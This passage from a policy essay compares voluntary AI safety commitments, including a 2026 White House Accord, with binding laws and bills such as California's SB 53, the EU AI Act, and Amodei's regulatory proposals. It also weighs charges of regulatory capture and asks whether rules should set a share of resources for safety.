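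Voluntary commitments have a mixed record of preventing regulation. American film studios have rated their own films since 1968, and Congress has never imposed a rating system, though constitutional protection of free speech would have made that difficult anyway. The vaping company Juul stopped selling most of its flavours in shops in 2018, but little more than a year later the federal government acted against flavoured cartridges, though it exempted menthol. The White House commitments of 2023 did not prevent regulation either. Three months later, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. That order lasted until Trump won the next election and cancelled it on returning to office.

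Voluntary action can have a downside even if laws eventually follow. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of firms, activists and regulators, shows that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Saving the cost of a regulator might justify a two-year wait in a slow-moving industry, but the wait is harder to justify when companies train several generations of models in that time.

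### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Because nearly all the leading American developers signed, the accord resembles the case in which Malhotra and colleagues found that officials lost the most interest in stricter rules.

The Accord takes up a single page. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, it makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and lists four layers of control:

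- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding national security agreements with companies criticizes the Accord's wording as weak. He complains that the companies only "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls, which nobody could ever show to be false. He overlooks the closing line, in which the companies say they are committed to adopting them. But the Accord had no dates or penalties, so a company that did nothing for a year could have said it was still working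 on it.

The deadlines came on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

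Outsiders will be able to check in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. They will find it much harder to judge how good the auditor is, because the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* adds that the Accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Anthropic and OpenAI already had board safety committees and had arranged for outside evaluators, so the other signatories probably have more to do to meet the deadlines.

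The Accord does not mention slowing down, which Amodei had called for two weeks earlier. Critics also think it is weaker than its 2023 predecessor, under which companies met only about half of the researchers' indicators. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, says in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* that the earlier commitments at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, but that self-regulation has consistently failed. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, asks in the same article whether companies should have the power to make decisions with such broad social consequences. A more detailed pledge would probably satisfy neither of them, because the companies would still be regulating themselves.

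Other federal arrangements were also voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an order in June encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before its release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials discussed a framework for frontier models with the largest companies in August but did not publish it, which annoyed smaller companies. Under the allocation framing, this secrecy is perhaps a more serious fault than the lack of penalties, because a start-up or a patients' group can't object to a framework it has never seen.

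The administration may go further. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law. Kupor said in October that the government wouldn't just "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force is considering whether the law should require developers to report security breaches. The task force's report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

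### What laws and bills leave to companies

California and the European Union already have binding rules, and members of Congress have proposed three more sets. The table compares them with the Accord and with what Amodei has asked for. A legally binding rule can still leave the main decision to the company.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | What it leaves to the company |
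|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Whether to comply, whom to hire, how to test and when to release |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Publishing a safety framework and following it; reporting serious incidents | What the framework says, including how much risk is acceptable |
| EU AI Act | Law | Testing the most capable models, reducing their risks, securing them and reporting serious incidents | How to meet these duties, subject to the European Commission's review |
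| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Federal evaluations, with a power to block dangerous models | Most safety standards, because the bill sets no binding federal ones |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | How to make the model safe enough for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm that models do to third parties without their developers intending it | Much of the next 18 months, before most of its measures would start |
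| Amodei, June 2026 | Proposal | Independent tests for four risks, with a government power to block release | How to pass the tests, and how to handle every other harm |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Proposal | Mandatory tests, evaluators inside companies, a power to block training and a waiting period | How to use the waiting time |

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, lets the state enforce a developer's own safety framework. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If such a company breaches its framework, the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation. The law does little to limit revisions, since a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

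The $1 million fine is also small. Anthropic took in that much from paying customers about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. In the two-firm example, a company gains $1 billion by skipping the precaution, so California would have to prove 1,000 violations to cancel that gain. Bad publicity might deter companies more than the fine does.

The EU AI Act has larger penalties. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. For a company with revenue of $30 billion a year, 3% is $900 million, which nearly matches the gain from skipping the precaution. But a company that expected to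 escape detection half the time could still profit from skipping it.

The American bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who has to act first. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need government approval before releasing a finished model. If the government can only block a model, the company can release it unless officials object, so an understaffed regulator would let most models through.

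The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which comes closest to what Amodei and Pachocki want. Most of the law would take effect only after 18 months, which is as long as the takeoff period in Gan's model. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety employee, told the Associated Press that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". If he is right, companies could release many models before then. Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because a new regulator has to hire people who understand the models, and the companies pay them very well.

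### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's demands grew stricter during 2026. In January he still thought transparency laws like SB 53 were the right place to start. Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* that California had passed SB 53 nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, while Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. If light rules took that long, little time would be left for stronger ones.

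By June, Amodei had largely accepted this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explained that Anthropic had asked only for transparency at first because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have produced paperwork while missing the real dangers. Now that models could find serious weaknesses in software, he wanted AI regulated like cars, aircraft and drugs.

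Under Amodei's June proposal, a qualified outsider would test every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could do the testing or license private organisations to do it. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk of one of these four kinds, and Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism. He adds that stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear material.

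According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called in late November for a power to block training as well as release when a model passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wanted the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to build its successors. These changes make sense if, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests, much of the danger now arises before a model's release.

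Limiting the regulator to four risks can be defended on public-benefit grounds, since nearly everybody wants to prevent an epidemic, and a narrow power is harder for a president to misuse against a company he dislikes. But the list is also a choice of priorities. The regulator could block a model that helped terrorists but not one that encouraged suicidal teenagers to kill themselves. Other laws might cover that harm, but Amodei's licensed testers would not be looking for it.

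Amodei's comparison with both aircraft and drugs, like his phrase "unacceptable risks", also leaves open whether regulators should weigh a model's benefits against its risks. An inspector who certifies an aircraft doesn't consider how badly the passengers need to fly, although the agency does weigh costs when it writes the rules. Drug regulators weigh each medicine's benefits against its risks, and will approve a fairly dangerous one if it treats a fatal disease. A regulator that treated AI models like aircraft would block a risky model even if it might cure many patients, whereas one that treated them like drugs would take the patients' loss into account.

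### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them in their own favour. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing this strategy. The American Conservative similarly complained that pacing would create a cartel. Frazier (2026) warns more generally in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that high compliance costs and vague safety standards can favour established companies and concentrate power.

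Other critics think the companies want rules too weak to matter. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, summed up the Accord as "We agree not to be regulated". Hashim writes that Anthropic has watered down bills. A company could want both strict rules for newcomers and lenient ones for itself.

A testing law that costs every developer the same amount could close a start-up but have little effect on the largest company. If the cost were $5 million a year, it would be 25% of revenue for a start-up that earns $20 million, 1% for a company that earns $500 million and less than 0.02% for one that earns $30 billion.

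Amodei replies that the laws he has supported exempt small companies. Frazier notes that Amodei cites SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose provisions apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The start-up in the example would pay nothing, while Anthropic would have to comply. This is a good answer to the claim that such laws were designed to crush start-ups. Frazier adds that start-ups dispute whether the exemptions free them from extra burdens. They might be right if, for instance, large customers began asking every supplier for the same documents.

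The answer is weaker for the June proposal. As Amodei describes it, whether a developer must undergo testing depends on the compute used to train a model, with no mention of revenue. A new company that had raised several billion dollars and sold nothing yet could have to pass the same tests as Google. That may be right, since a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever trains it, but the law would then burden some of Anthropic's challengers as well as Anthropic.

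The proposed waiting period could instead weaken the leading company's position. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies only after it trains a model that advances the frontier. If a law copied that condition, the leading company would have to wait 60 to 90 days, while the companies behind it could catch up without waiting. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose such a law.

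If a company lobbied for a requirement that raised its rivals' costs without reducing any risk, or privately weakened a rule it supported in public, that would be strong evidence of capture. Anthropic's draft bill overriding parts of state law, which Nathan Calvin criticised, deserves attention for the second reason. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence against capture. A company asking the law to require what it already does, as Amodei does with embedded evaluators, is much weaker evidence of capture, because a cynical company would ask for that to burden its rivals and a sincere one would ask because it thought the practice worked.

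Legislators could therefore judge each provision separately. They could write the thresholds themselves, publish what every company asked them to change, and hear from start-ups and from people who will never use the models. The August 2026 framework failed this test regardless of its contents, because it was not published.

### Does any rule set the safety share?

None of these laws, bills or proposals sets a minimum share of compute, staff or money for safety, although the AI Futures Project and others have suggested minimum compute shares. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to disclose what share of these resources goes to safety, but a company could choose to include that share in its framework.

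The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to regulating how companies allocate resources to safety. Signatories promise that their managers will oversee the allocation of "appropriate" staff, money and compute to the people responsible for systemic risks. This at least makes resources something a regulator may ask about. But an executive who favoured giving safety 2% of compute and one who favoured 30% could both call their choice appropriate, for the same reason that both could claim to be benefiting humanity.

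Lawmakers have a good reason not to dictate what share of their compute AI companies use for safety. An aviation regulator tests whether an aircraft is safe and doesn't tell the manufacturer how much to spend on safety. A company that can meet the standard with 5% of its compute has no reason to use 20%, and a fixed share would reward companies for relabelling capability research as safety work.

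This reasoning depends on good tests, and AI developers often cannot tell whether a model is dangerous. A regulator might therefore reasonably look at the resources a company puts into safety as well as the results. Even then, requiring companies to disclose the share of resources they devote to safety, along with the total and the definitions used, seems better than mandating a particular share. Nobody knows the right figure, and disclosure would help people find out whether companies that spend more on safety have fewer accidents.

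A regulator that sets only a safety standard still influences the share of staff and chips that a company puts into safety. In the example of the finished model, six more months of work would cut the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.4%. The company could release the model at once if the regulator accepted a 1% chance. If the limit were 0.5%, the company would have to keep its staff and chips on safety for most of the six months, and patients would have to wait. By choosing the limit, the regulator would decide how much the company and the patients gave up.
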